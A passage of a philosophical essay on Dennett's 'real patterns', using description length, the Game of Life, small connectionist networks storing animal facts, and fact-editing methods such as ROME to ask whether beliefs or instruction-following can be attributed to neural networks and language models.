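Dennett also needed a standard for when a pattern is real. In 1981 he considered a lectern, which behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He excluded it because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict anything about a lectern that we couldn't already predict. But the intentional stance doesn't help the Martians predict anything new about a stockbroker either. A standard that counts the stockbroker as a believer and excludes the lectern can't depend on what a particular observer can already predict.

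Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposed one using six pictures, labeled A to F, each made of 900 dots. A program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, to make five black bars. Random noise then spoiled some of the dots. In the version of the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008), the noise levels are 25% for A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F.

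Suppose we want to send somebody one of these pictures. We can always send the "bit map", which gives the color of every dot and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than this sort of verbatim list. Conversely, Dennett counted a pattern as real if the data have a description shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For picture D, we could send the rule for the bars and add that dots 57, 88 and a few others are exceptions.

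The saving depends on how we send the exceptions. The simplest way is to give the position of each one, which takes 10 bits, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. With 90 exceptions that already comes to 900 bits, so nothing is saved. A better way is to number all the possible arrangements of exceptions and send one number. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ ways to place 90 exceptions among 900 dots, so the number takes about 418 bits, plus a few more to say that there are 90. In general, if each dot has a probability p of being an exception, the lowest achievable average cost per dot is the binary entropy,

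H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this is 0.469 bits, and 900 · 0.469 is about 422. If the noise level is the chance that a dot has the wrong color, the results for the six pictures are as follows.

| Picture | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to list each position | Bits with the best code, 900·H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
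| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Stating the rule also takes bits, and picture A leaves 170 for it and picture E only 77. In ASCII, at eight bits per character, even the phrase "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes 224 bits. Described in English, picture A would therefore have no real pattern, although anyone can see the bars. A code designed for stripes could state the rule much more briefly. A bigger picture would also help, because the rule stays the same length however many dots it covers. At 25% noise, a picture with ten times as many dots would save almost 1,700 bits before subtracting the length of the rule.

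Sending just the letter "A" to identify a picture would be cheating. A general system of names needs a different name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures, so the names would be about as long, on average, as the bit maps. Dennett concluded that proper names are a maximally inefficient way to state a generalization, and a list of networks that follow instructions is inefficient in the same way.

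### Gliders

Dennett's next example, John Conway's Game of Life, is closer to a neural network because simple arithmetic produces everything that happens in it. It has a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbors are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

Here is what happens to five cells on an otherwise empty grid.

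| Tick | Cells that are on (row, column) |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1,2) (2,3) (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) |
| 1 | (2,1) (2,3) (3,2) (3,3) (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,3) (3,1) (3,3) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,2) (3,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) |
| 4 | (2,3) (3,4) (4,2) (4,3) (4,4) |

The lists include every fact about the cells, but most readers will see no pattern in them. The last row is the first row with 1 added to every number. The shape has moved one cell down and one to the right, and will do so again every four ticks. Players call it a glider. After 400 ticks it will be 100 rows lower and 100 columns further right, unless it runs into something. A computer that gets this result by applying the rule to every cell on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 has to do 400 million updates.

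The bar-code rule shortens a description, whereas the concept of a glider mainly shortens a calculation. The five starting cells and the rule of the game are already a very short description of everything the glider will do, so the word "glider" hardly shortens it. Dennett conflates the two kinds of saving. He discusses a Life configuration of about ten trillion cells that works as a computer and plays chess, and calls the "scale of compression" stupendous because we can think about good chess moves instead of updating trillions of cells. A Martian doesn't need to save time, but one who only ever updated cells would lack the generalization that any such group of five cells, anywhere on any grid, will travel in the same way until something interferes with it.

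### What a pattern compresses in a language model

For a language model, the data are its outputs over many prompts. Suppose we give a model 1,000 prompts, half asking for a reply in French and half in English, and record only the language of each reply, which is always one of the two. The full record takes 1,000 bits, even for a reader who already has the prompts. If 95% of the replies are in the language requested, that reader can reconstruct the record from the rule "it replies in the language requested" and a list of exceptions. The list takes about 286 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. If the model got the language right only half the time, the rule would save nothing. Occasional failures therefore make the description longer but don't refute the rule.

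The bits needed to record exceptions are harder to count when the data are complete replies. A description then has to assign a probability p to each possible reply, and recording a reply takes log₂(1/p) bits. "The model follows instructions" makes most strings of words very unlikely but leaves the wording of a good answer open, so it shortens the record but doesn't come close to reproducing it. Dennett allowed for such inexact descriptions, since we sometimes want an exact copy, sometimes care only about how much noise there is, and sometimes ignore the noise. People who report that a model follows 95% of its instructions care about how much noise there is but not where it occurs.

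The weights also compress the outputs. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 6.5 trillion bits, which is tiny next to a table of its outputs for every prompt that would fit in its input. The weights are the obvious description to use for reproducing the behavior exactly, but Dennett's criterion requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map. Both the weights and the generalization about instructions meet that requirement, so a pattern can be real and still follow completely from the weights. Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance are better than those from the design and intentional stances, but usually require too much computation to be practical. None of this supports the entailment reading.

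### Does the pattern have to be somewhere in the network?

Fodor thought beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in people's behavior matches a pattern of structures in their brains. On his view, the brain is like the program that made the six pictures, which contains a perfect bar-code rule and then adds the noise.

Dennett made a second set of pictures to show that a pattern need not be written into the program that produces it. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced vertical lines, so that dark areas faded gradually into light ones. A program then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave them all the color of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, even though no step in the process referred to bars or edges. "Ten black, ten white" describes these pictures too, but it corresponds to nothing in the program. Dennett compares this with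 birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing any statement of them.

In the same way, a model could reliably answer in the requested language because of many small tendencies in its weights, with no part that represents the request as a whole. The generalization that it answers in the requested language would still be true and useful, but the pattern in its outputs would not prove that such a part exists.

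The two kinds of picture differ in their exceptions. The first program nearly always puts its edges exactly at dots 10, 20, 30 and so on, while the second more often puts them one dot to either side. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore this difference and use the simpler description. Someone who wants to know how a picture was made should look at those misplaced edges. A model's failures to follow instructions may be informative for the same reason.

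### Does it depend on the language of description?

Whether picture A passed the test depended on how briefly we could state the rule. In a similar example, Dennett considers picture B written as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots. A clean stretch of ten black and ten white dots becomes FFC00. Noise of 10% changes about a third of the digits, and Dennett thought a reader would then struggle to tell the series from a random one. He concluded that the pattern would be there all along, "but just invisible to us".

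A standard theorem about description length partly supports Dennett. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same data differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. With enough data, a reduction in description length that keeps growing will exceed the length of the translator. But the translator can be enormous. One that translates the vocabulary of weights into the vocabulary of "instructions" would have to include a good part of the English language.

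Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher who co-edited a 2026 book on Dennett's idea, has proposed a stricter standard. As the website Geometry Matters summarizes it, a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. With a long enough table of which states count as which moves, we could find a chess game in the molecules of a brick, but the game's structure would come from the table. Millhouse's standard counts against such a pattern. It is less clear how the standard applies to "follows instructions". That pattern also needs a long interpretation, the English language, but people developed English for other purposes, and the same interpretation serves for every model. Millhouse still wants to keep the general approach. Interviewed in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he disputes the view that simplified or idealized models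 are all useful fictions, and says that information theory can show how we learn something about reality from them.

In "Pattern and Being", John Haugeland based the objectivity of patterns on standards instead of on saved bits. According to a participant in *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online discussion of that paper, Haugeland held that we perceive a pattern objectively insofar as constitutive standards, such as rules or norms, govern it and the other objects in its domain. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* gives chess as the model case, since we can recognize rooks and pawns as such because we know the standards of chess. It also objects that Haugeland's account makes objectivity too much like convention.

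The French and English prompts show why standards might matter. A model could reply in the wrong language 95% of the time. The rule "It replies in the language that was not requested" would compress its record to about 286 bits, the same as the original rule did for the other model. Nobody would say that this model follows instructions. An instruction sets a standard for the reply, and we can't tell from a count of bits which replies meet it. Dennett could answer that both models show real patterns and that we call only one of them "following instructions". That seems right, but then compressibility is only a test for whether there is a pattern, and we need something else to decide whether that pattern counts as following instructions.

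### Two real patterns in the same data

Dennett accepted that different patterns in the same data can be equally real. In his example, Jones bets on the next dot using the plain bar-code rule and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown uses a more complicated rule that captures some order in what Jones treats as noise, and he is wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money. Over 900 dots, Jones's exceptions take about 823 bits to list and Brown's about 258, so Brown gives the shorter description unless his rule takes over 565 bits more to state than Jones's. With enough data, Brown's description is always shorter. Jones can still reply that his rule is easier to use and lets him place more bets.

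In a harder case, two people interpret the behavior of a woman called Ella. They are right about equally often but on different occasions, and one predicts that she will kill herself while the other does not. Dennett held that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpretation correct, even after the event. He allowed that examining her brain shortly beforehand would favor one prediction, but said that this would mean leaving the intentional stance.

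Similarly, one engineer might think that a language model follows instructions, and another that it writes whatever users tend to approve of. The two hypotheses lead to the same prediction for nearly every prompt. The predictions differ when a user gives an instruction whose result the user won't like, and that case may matter most. If Dennett is right, a long record of successful predictions might never favor one hypothesis over the other. Engineers with access to the weights have less reason than Dennett's interpreters to rely only on that record.

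James Ladyman and Don Ross wanted to avoid this abundance of patterns. Their 2007 definition, quoted in McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), requires a real pattern to be projectable and to have an encoding more economical than the bit map. They measure economy by "logical depth", roughly the amount of computing needed to produce the data from a very short description. They also require that no physically possible device could make the same predictions from a more economical real pattern. On this definition, "follows instructions" would not count as a real pattern if a more economical one allowed the same predictions.

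McAllister objects that the last condition leaves at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. Measurements of sea level contain several. The sea surface is about twenty kilometers farther from the earth's center at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is about 150 meters higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. Tides, winds and currents cause smaller differences. Each pattern has its own cause, and the others are noise relative to it.

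McAllister also rejects compressibility. Suppose that a physical cause leaves a pattern P in some data, and that P compresses the data better than a spurious pattern Q. By changing the other causes, we could produce new data that still contain P but that Q compresses better. So compressibility depends partly on the noise, which has nothing to do with whether P has a cause. As for projectability, any pattern is present in any data if we allow enough noise, and McAllister considers every cutoff arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are real.

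McAllister's argument about causes is good and gives another reason not to infer a network's parts from its behavior. His argument about cutoffs is weaker. For dots that are as likely to be black as white, the savings vanish at 50% noise, a figure that comes from the mathematics, not from anyone's preferences. Dennett's bettors would go broke at that level. Dennett makes the same point about astrology, saying that nobody has ever got rich by betting on its patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Even if we followed McAllister and called every pattern real, we would still have to ask which ones are worth betting on.

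### The intentional stance toward language models

Some philosophers and computer scientists have applied Dennett's stance to language models. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argued that we attribute understanding to other people because it lets us predict them without knowing how they work, and that the question is when it would make sense to treat language models the same way. They were responding to critics such as Murray Shanahan, who claimed in 2022 that when we ask a model for the capital of the Netherlands, we are really asking which word is most likely to come next, given the statistics of its training text. Although that may describe the mechanism correctly, anyone who wants to use it to predict the reply has to know which word is likely, and the practical way to find out is to know that the capital is Amsterdam.

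Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT. After it told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine, he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, and it answered that he was not. We could not hope to predict such an answer by tracing the electronics. According to Frankish, the design stance lets us expect only that the reply will be suitable. To predict the particular reply, we have to treat the input as a question with a meaning.

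Even so, Frankish concluded that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action, using an approach he considers generous because it puts no conditions on what is inside the system. Philosophers who hold that beliefs are internal states with a role in reasoning would require more. Dennett's own principle of parsimony also rules out saying that a thermostat believes the room is too hot, because the same device could control the water level in a tank. By that principle, saying that a model "replies in the language requested" is safer than saying that it "wants to help", unless the stronger claim predicts something extra.

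In *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, the blogger jacktlab uses the two black boxes to argue that a language model must have compressed its training text by finding something like the text's meaning. The smallest version of Llama 3 he discusses has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15,000 billion tokens. At 16 bits per weight, that leaves less than a hundredth of a bit for each token, so the model can't have memorized the text. A model that predicts new text well must have picked up regularities of some kind, but jacktlab is guessing about which ones. Dennett's second set of pictures shows why such a guess is risky, since a person who saw only the finished bars would probably have guessed the wrong program.

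## Two small networks that store the same facts

Examining a network with a few dozen weights takes less guesswork. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained two such networks to support the claim that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work like that. Their discussion of the networks themselves matters more here, because it applies Fodor's argument about disjunctions to weights.

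### What common sense expects of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues used the term "propositional modularity" for a view they attributed to common sense, that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and help to cause other beliefs and behavior. "Functionally discrete" means roughly that a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else.

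In their example about causes, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which belief he used, even if the other was also in his memory.

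Semantic networks, an older type of computer model, work the way we would intuitively expect. Each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts involved. If we delete a proposition's node, the model loses that proposition and no other, and a search through the model can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

### Networks A and B

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. That makes 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights out of them and five biases, or 73 numbers. Each input encodes a sentence, with eight digits for the animal and eight for what it is said to have. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on sixteen sentences until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B the same way on the same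 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

| Code for what the animal has | Dogs (11000011) | Cats (11001100) | Fish (11110000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur (00001111) | true | true | not trained |
| paws (00110011) | true | true | not trained |
| fleas (00111111) | true | true | false |
| legs (00111100) | true | not trained | false |
| scales (00110000) | false | not trained | true |
| fins (00001100) | false | false | true |
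| gills (00000011) | not trained | false | true |
| eggs (11001000) | not trained | not trained | true (B only) |

Network A also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Ramsey and colleagues mention this in reply to critics who said that such networks cannot generalize.

The codes make this less impressive than it sounds. Leaving eggs aside, everything that dogs and cats have is coded with four or six 1s, and everything that fish have is coded with two. So a simple rule covers all sixteen sentences without any knowledge of zoology. The rule is to count the 1s in the second half of the input, add 4 if the animal is a fish, and answer "true" if the total is between 3 and 7. "Dogs have fur" gives 4 and "Fish have scales" gives 6, which are both in range, while "Dogs have fins" gives 2 and "Fish have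 legs" gives 8, which are not. The rule also gives the right answer for all five combinations that Network A was not trained on. Two hidden units would be enough to implement it, one detecting totals above 3 and the other detecting totals above 7.

Network A may not use this rule, since other methods fit the same sixteen sentences. But the rule shows that a network could get "Cats have legs" right because of a regularity in the code, and might not need to store the sixteen "facts" separately.

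### No separate part for each sentence

Ramsey and colleagues first argued that nothing in Network A corresponds to a single belief. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to the network's output for any one sentence, and each also contributes to the outputs for other sentences. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of "Dogs have fur" played a causal role in its answer about something else. They also said that Network B differs from Network A in many places, and that no identifiable part of the difference is the belief that fish have eggs.

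Stich had already described this effect in 1988 in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky. He imagined a network that answers yes to "Did the hippie touch the debutante?" and is then retrained to answer no. A symbolic model could make the change by adding a "not" to one stored formula, whereas retraining changes weights throughout the network.

The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks, because two networks that start from different random weights will usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences. To find out what "Fish have eggs" contributed to the difference, one would have to start both networks from the same weights, or train many of each and compare the groups.

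One reply is that the beliefs are in the activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and another sentence gives another set of values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last and activations don't. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you may not have thought about it before today, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. Another reply is that the belief could be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. They accepted that such dispositions last, but said that they are not discrete. The same weights produce all of them, so we can't say that one disposition had an effect in a given case and another didn't.

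### Erasing one sentence

Another reply is that the separate parts exist but are hard to see. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory. Nobody would find the sentence by glancing at the memory, but someone who knew the system could erase that sentence without changing any other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a hidden encoding of this sort, and that finding one would "seriously" undermine their argument. They thought it was up to the critics to show that such an encoding was likely.

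In the paper's table of codes, the code for "eggs" begins with 11 and every other code begins with 00. The ninth and tenth input units are therefore on for "Fish have eggs" and off for all of the original sixteen sentences. Standard training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit it comes from, so only "Fish have eggs" changes the eight weights that lead from these two units to the hidden units.

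Nothing we do to these eight weights can affect the other sixteen answers, because each weight is multiplied by 0 whenever the network processes one of those sentences. Yet changing them is enough to reverse the answer about eggs. Write w9, w10 and so on for the weights that lead from the input units to one of the hidden units. The second half of "Fish have eggs" adds w9 + w10 + w13 to that unit's sum, and the second half of "Fish have legs" adds w11 + w12 + w13 + w14. If we reset w9 and w10 so that

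w9 + w10 = w11 + w12 + w14,

and do the same for the other three hidden units, the network will treat the two sentences exactly alike. Since its output for "Fish have legs" is below 0.1, its output for "Fish have eggs" will be too. It has lost the seventeenth sentence and kept the other sixteen, just as Henry forgot only about the keys.

The same trick does not work for "Dogs have fur". As lists of digits, the codes satisfy

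"Dogs have fur" = "Dogs have paws" + "Cats have fur" − "Cats have paws".

The sum that a hidden unit receives for the sentence on the left is therefore fixed by the sums it receives for the three on the right. Any change to the incoming weights that preserves those three sums also preserves the sum for "Dogs have fur", so Ramsey and colleagues were right to say that this sentence is mixed up with others. A looser edit might still succeed if it disturbs the other sums too little to change any of their answers.

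Separability therefore seems to come in degrees, depending on how much the input for one sentence overlaps with the inputs for the rest. Ramsey and colleagues treated it as something that a whole class of networks lacks. They could reply that the eight weights concern eggs in general, since resetting them would also change the output for "Dogs have eggs", and that these weights produce the right answer only with the help of weights that other sentences use. Both points are true, but it is not obvious that human beliefs are any more separable. As Ramsey and colleagues pointed out, someone who had never heard of refrigerators could not believe that the keys were in one.

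### Distributed and discrete

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel took the 1990 argument to rest on the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They presented a network of their own as a counterexample and concluded that connectionism and common-sense psychology are complementary theories.

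Ramsey answered that no part of their network is both truly distributed and causally discrete. He could say the same about the eight egg weights. But his answer combines two meanings of "distributed". It can mean that the information about one sentence is spread over many weights, and the egg weights meet that condition because they lead to all four hidden units. It can also mean that each weight serves many sentences at once, which philosophers call superpositional storage. In the second sense, nothing distributed is discrete by definition, but this doesn't show how much of a real network's storage is superpositional.

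In 2000, Daniel Haybron distinguished superposition from distribution and argued that any problem with explaining a network's behavior by some of the information stored in it comes from superposition rather than distribution. He then gave a preliminary account of causation in networks under which even superposition does not rule out such explanations.

Haybron's account built on a proposal by the philosopher Andy Clark, which Stich describes and criticizes in *Do True Believers Exist?* Clark accepted that it must make sense to say which belief caused an action, but he did not think the belief had to be a separate part of the system. He proposed that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted that way without it. Suppose I see a car crash and call for help. I wouldn't have called if I hadn't believed there was a crash, but I would have called whether or not I believed that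 cats have fur. We can say this without knowing how either belief is stored.

Stich replied with a version of the Clouseau example in which the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion and the belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test then wrongly implies that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a familiar problem for counterfactual theories of causation, and it arises whenever a second sufficient cause would have produced the same effect without the first.

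The first half of the test is also hard to apply to trained networks, because there are several ways to determine what Network A would be like if it had not stored "Dogs have fur". We could retrain it to answer "false", train a new network without that sentence, or look for the smallest change in the weights that reverses the answer. These methods would produce different networks, which might give different answers about cats, so Clark's test has a definite result only after someone chooses a method. The choice matters less for "Fish have eggs" in Network B, because we can remove that sentence without changing the answers to the other sixteen.

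Stich (1994) reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark later came to deny that common sense is committed to beliefs being straightforward causes. Clark borrowed Dennett's view that anything we can reliably predict from the intentional stance has beliefs, but added that a believer must also be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept and be capable of conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubted that his cat could judge that it had misapplied a concept, but said that members of his family would vigorously insist that it has beliefs. More seriously, he complained that philosophers on every side, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing research to find out.

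Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that a "minimalist" account of common-sense psychology fits the evidence about how people understand belief. On that account, connectionism does not threaten common-sense psychology. This seems the right answer for anyone mainly concerned with whether people have beliefs. It does not settle whether a given network has separable parts for separate facts, which we can find out only by examining the network.

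Stich himself came to doubt that "there are no beliefs" follows from "common sense is wrong about beliefs". Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist, whereas chemists who believed in phlogiston were describing something that doesn't. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues had said that telling such cases apart is a judgment call. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich went further and suspected that the claim that beliefs don't exist is neither true nor false.

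### A chaotically disjunctive set

Ramsey and colleagues' second argument is about many networks at once. Networks A and B both store "Dogs have fur". Training more networks on a few more or a few fewer sentences would produce others that also store it, each as different from A and B as A and B are from each other. We ordinarily treat "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectable predicate, since we use it in generalizations about what people will say and do. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, the networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no projectable features that a connectionist could describe. From the connectionist's point of view, they write, these networks are "simply a chaotically disjunctive set".

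A note credits Fodor with suggesting this way of making the point, which is the kind reading of "invisible" applied to weights. In 1974, Fodor thought that the lack of a matching lower-level kind showed that psychology was autonomous, whereas Ramsey and colleagues thought it counted against the existence of beliefs. They could draw the opposite conclusion because they assumed that the networks were rival psychological theories. If the networks only described how the brain carries out a psychological process, the mismatch would be what Fodor expected. Someone who studies a trained language model doesn't have to choose between these two views of the networks, because the weights are there whatever psychological theory is true.

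Smolensky replied in the mid-1990s with *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology: A case for belief*. One can make such a case with geometry. A network's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so every network with a given architecture is a point in "weight space". The networks that store a given sentence occupy a region of that space, and the question is whether the region has any interesting properties.

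For a network without hidden units, it does. Let x be the code for a sentence p, with an extra 1 at the end so that the bias can count as one more weight, and let w be the list of weights. The network computes the score w·x, which is the sum of the weights from the input units that are on, plus the bias. A common output formula turns a score z into 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which exceeds 0.9 when z is above ln 9, or about 2.2. So the network stores p as true exactly when

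w·x > 2.2.

The weights that satisfy this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary. This lets us predict things that are not part of the definition of storing p. If two networks store p, a third network whose weights are the averages of theirs will store it too, because its score is the average of two scores above 2.2. We can also calculate how robustly a network stores p. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight 1s, and the extra one makes nine, so x has length √9 = 3. If a network's score for this sentence is 5.2, its weights must move a distance of at least (5.2 − 2.2)/3 = 1 before the output drops to 0.9. Being on that side of the boundary therefore looks like a projectable weight-level property, and it covers every network of this type that stores the sentence, however different the rest of its weights are.

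Unfortunately, no network of this type can store what Network A stores. Because each score is a sum of one part for the animal and another for what it has, plus the bias,

score("Dogs have legs") + score("Fish have scales") = score("Fish have legs") + score("Dogs have scales").

The two sentences on the left are true and the two on the right are false, so the scores on the left must add up to more than 4.4 and those on the right to less than −4.4. No weights can do both, which is the XOR problem again, and Network A needs hidden units for the same reason networks 1 and 2 did.

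With hidden units, the networks that store p still occupy a definite region, but its boundary is no longer flat, and averaging can fail. Swapping the two hidden units of network 2 from the XOR example gives a network that computes the same function. If we average the weights of the two networks, each incoming weight becomes 0, the average of 1 and −1, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. However, a network that stores p with some margin will still store it after a small enough change to its weights. This supports predictions about networks with nearly the same weights, but not about a network trained from a new random start.

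The region also depends on the input code. If we swapped the codes for "fur" and "scales", the weights that stored "Dogs have fur" would, without changing, store "Dogs have scales". "Stores the information that dogs have fur" therefore picks out a region of weight space only for networks that share an architecture and an input code. The weights never determined what a network's inputs mean, which makes this dependence less damaging, but it still limits the reply to Ramsey and colleagues, who said that indefinitely many networks could store the sentence and did not require them all to use one code.

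For networks with hidden units, then, a defender of the kind reading can say that the region only restates the behavior in terms of weights, as the four XOR equations do. I would accept this for most purposes, but the case without hidden units shows that it doesn't hold for networks in general. Whether such a region supports further predictions depends on the architecture.

Stich and Ted Warfield answered both critics in *Reply to Clark and Smolensky*, their paper on whether connectionist minds have beliefs. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, holds that Clark's argument survives their answer. He relies on a measure of how similarly two networks arrange their concepts. If networks with different weights arrange their activations alike, they share something that a connectionist can describe without listing cases. Calvo Garzon still sided with the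 eliminativists, because he thought Clark's position fails for another reason, concerning how beliefs could be causes.

Ramsey conceded more here than on discreteness. In his answer to Forster and Saidel, he said he was inclined to agree with them about projectability, and he explained what the 1990 paper should have claimed instead.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Some critics, including Dennett, doubted that networks like A and B could ever handle a few thousand propositions. Language models handle far more, so engineers can now try Henry's kind of forgetting on a large scale. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model. In one of their examples, the edited model treats the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

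ROME changes one table of weights, W, in one middle layer. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", this table receives a list of activations k and turns it into another list, Wk, which helps later layers to produce "Paris". The method first finds a list v that would lead to "Rome" instead. It then replaces W with

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. The new table turns k into v, as intended. For any other list of activations k′, the result changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by uᵀk′. The edit is therefore clean to the extent that uᵀk′ is close to 0 for everything else the model might be processing, and ROME uses statistics about typical activations to choose u with this in mind.

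The egg weights in Network B are a clear example of this, because they respond to two inputs that no other trained sentence uses. A language model has to fit many facts into a limited number of activations, so we should expect some overlap. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods under more realistic conditions. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with more than 95% in earlier tests, and the methods failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Methods may improve, but these results are closer than the earlier ones to what Ramsey and colleagues would have predicted.

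Even a clean edit would not prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers that seem to hold a fact, according to the tracing method used to motivate ROME, are not reliably the best layers to edit. It is also unclear which other answers an edit should change. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their directions from the Colosseum to the tower. A model that changes only its answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has acquired something less than a belief. If a great many answers change, the edit may have had side effects, or the model may have drawn the right conclusions.

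In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a research program that needs an answer to this sort of question. He argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is so, as well as the concepts those systems represent. His central challenge, "thought logging", is to build a system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. Such a log could be accurate even if no attitude had weights of its own, since it only has to list the attitudes the system has. It would be harder to justify an entry stating that the system reached its conclusion because of the train and not the hotel. That entry would require the kind of causal fact that Ramsey and colleagues thought a network like A could not supply.

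## When a higher-level description is true of a network

We can record in a thought log that a system reached its conclusion because of one belief and not another only if we know which of its internal states made the difference. A similar problem arises between levels of description. When network 1 computes XOR, the value of one hidden unit is also the number of inputs that are on. We could cite either the exact inputs or this number as the cause of the output. Philosophers have proposed a rule for choosing between such answers, and neural network researchers use a related idea in experiments.

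### Red or scarlet

Stephen Yablo's standard example, from 1992, is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, follows James Woodward in explaining why "because the target was scarlet" is a poor answer to why it pecked. That answer wrongly implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. Woodward's standard is that citing a cause should identify the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and nothing more. Philosophers call such a cause proportional to its effect. The standard does not always favor the more general answer. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, "because it was red" would be worse, since it would wrongly imply that the pigeon would also peck at crimson.

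Woodward also says that we can leave out lower-level detail only if changing it makes no further difference to the effect once we fix the value of the higher-level variable. Network 1 meets this condition if the higher-level variable is the sum of its inputs. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all add up to 1, and the output is 1 for all of them. Network 2 does not meet it, because its output is 1 for (1, 0) but 0 for (0.5, 0.5). So the sum is a proportional cause of the output in Network 1 but not in Network 2, and this difference does not depend on anyone's preference for short explanations.

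Ross uses proportionality to answer Sober's charge that the choice of level is a matter of taste. Sober had said that lower-level details at worst explain "too much". Ross replies that they can explain too little when the question is why people in general get lung cancer, rather than why one person did. Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 smoke, that all the smokers and nobody else get cancer, and that half the smokers inhale one of Sober's two carcinogens and half inhale the other. Smoking then accounts for all the variation in who gets cancer, while exposure to either carcinogen alone accounts for only a third (the squared correlation is 1/3). Removing one carcinogen from cigarettes would prevent only half the cases.

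Sober could answer that a list of both carcinogens accounts for everything too. Ross objects that scientists rarely explain things with such lists. Somewhere between 75 and 300 gene mutations cause retinitis pigmentosa, an eye disease, and a list of them would not explain why such different mutations have the same result. Biologists explain this by the death of light-sensitive cells in the retina, a step that all the mutations lead to. This step is at a lower level than the disease, so Ross concludes that the right cause may be at any level and that proportionality does not make the higher-level sciences autonomous. She also doubts that intervening on a disjunction has a clear meaning.

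Her reply to Sober works once someone has decided what to explain. "Why did this model ignore this request?" and "Why do models ignore requests?" may have answers at different levels, and we can choose between the questions only by our interests. Once we have chosen one, which cause fits it is a matter of fact, a conclusion weaker than the one Putnam wanted though still stronger than Sober allowed.

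### Two models and a map

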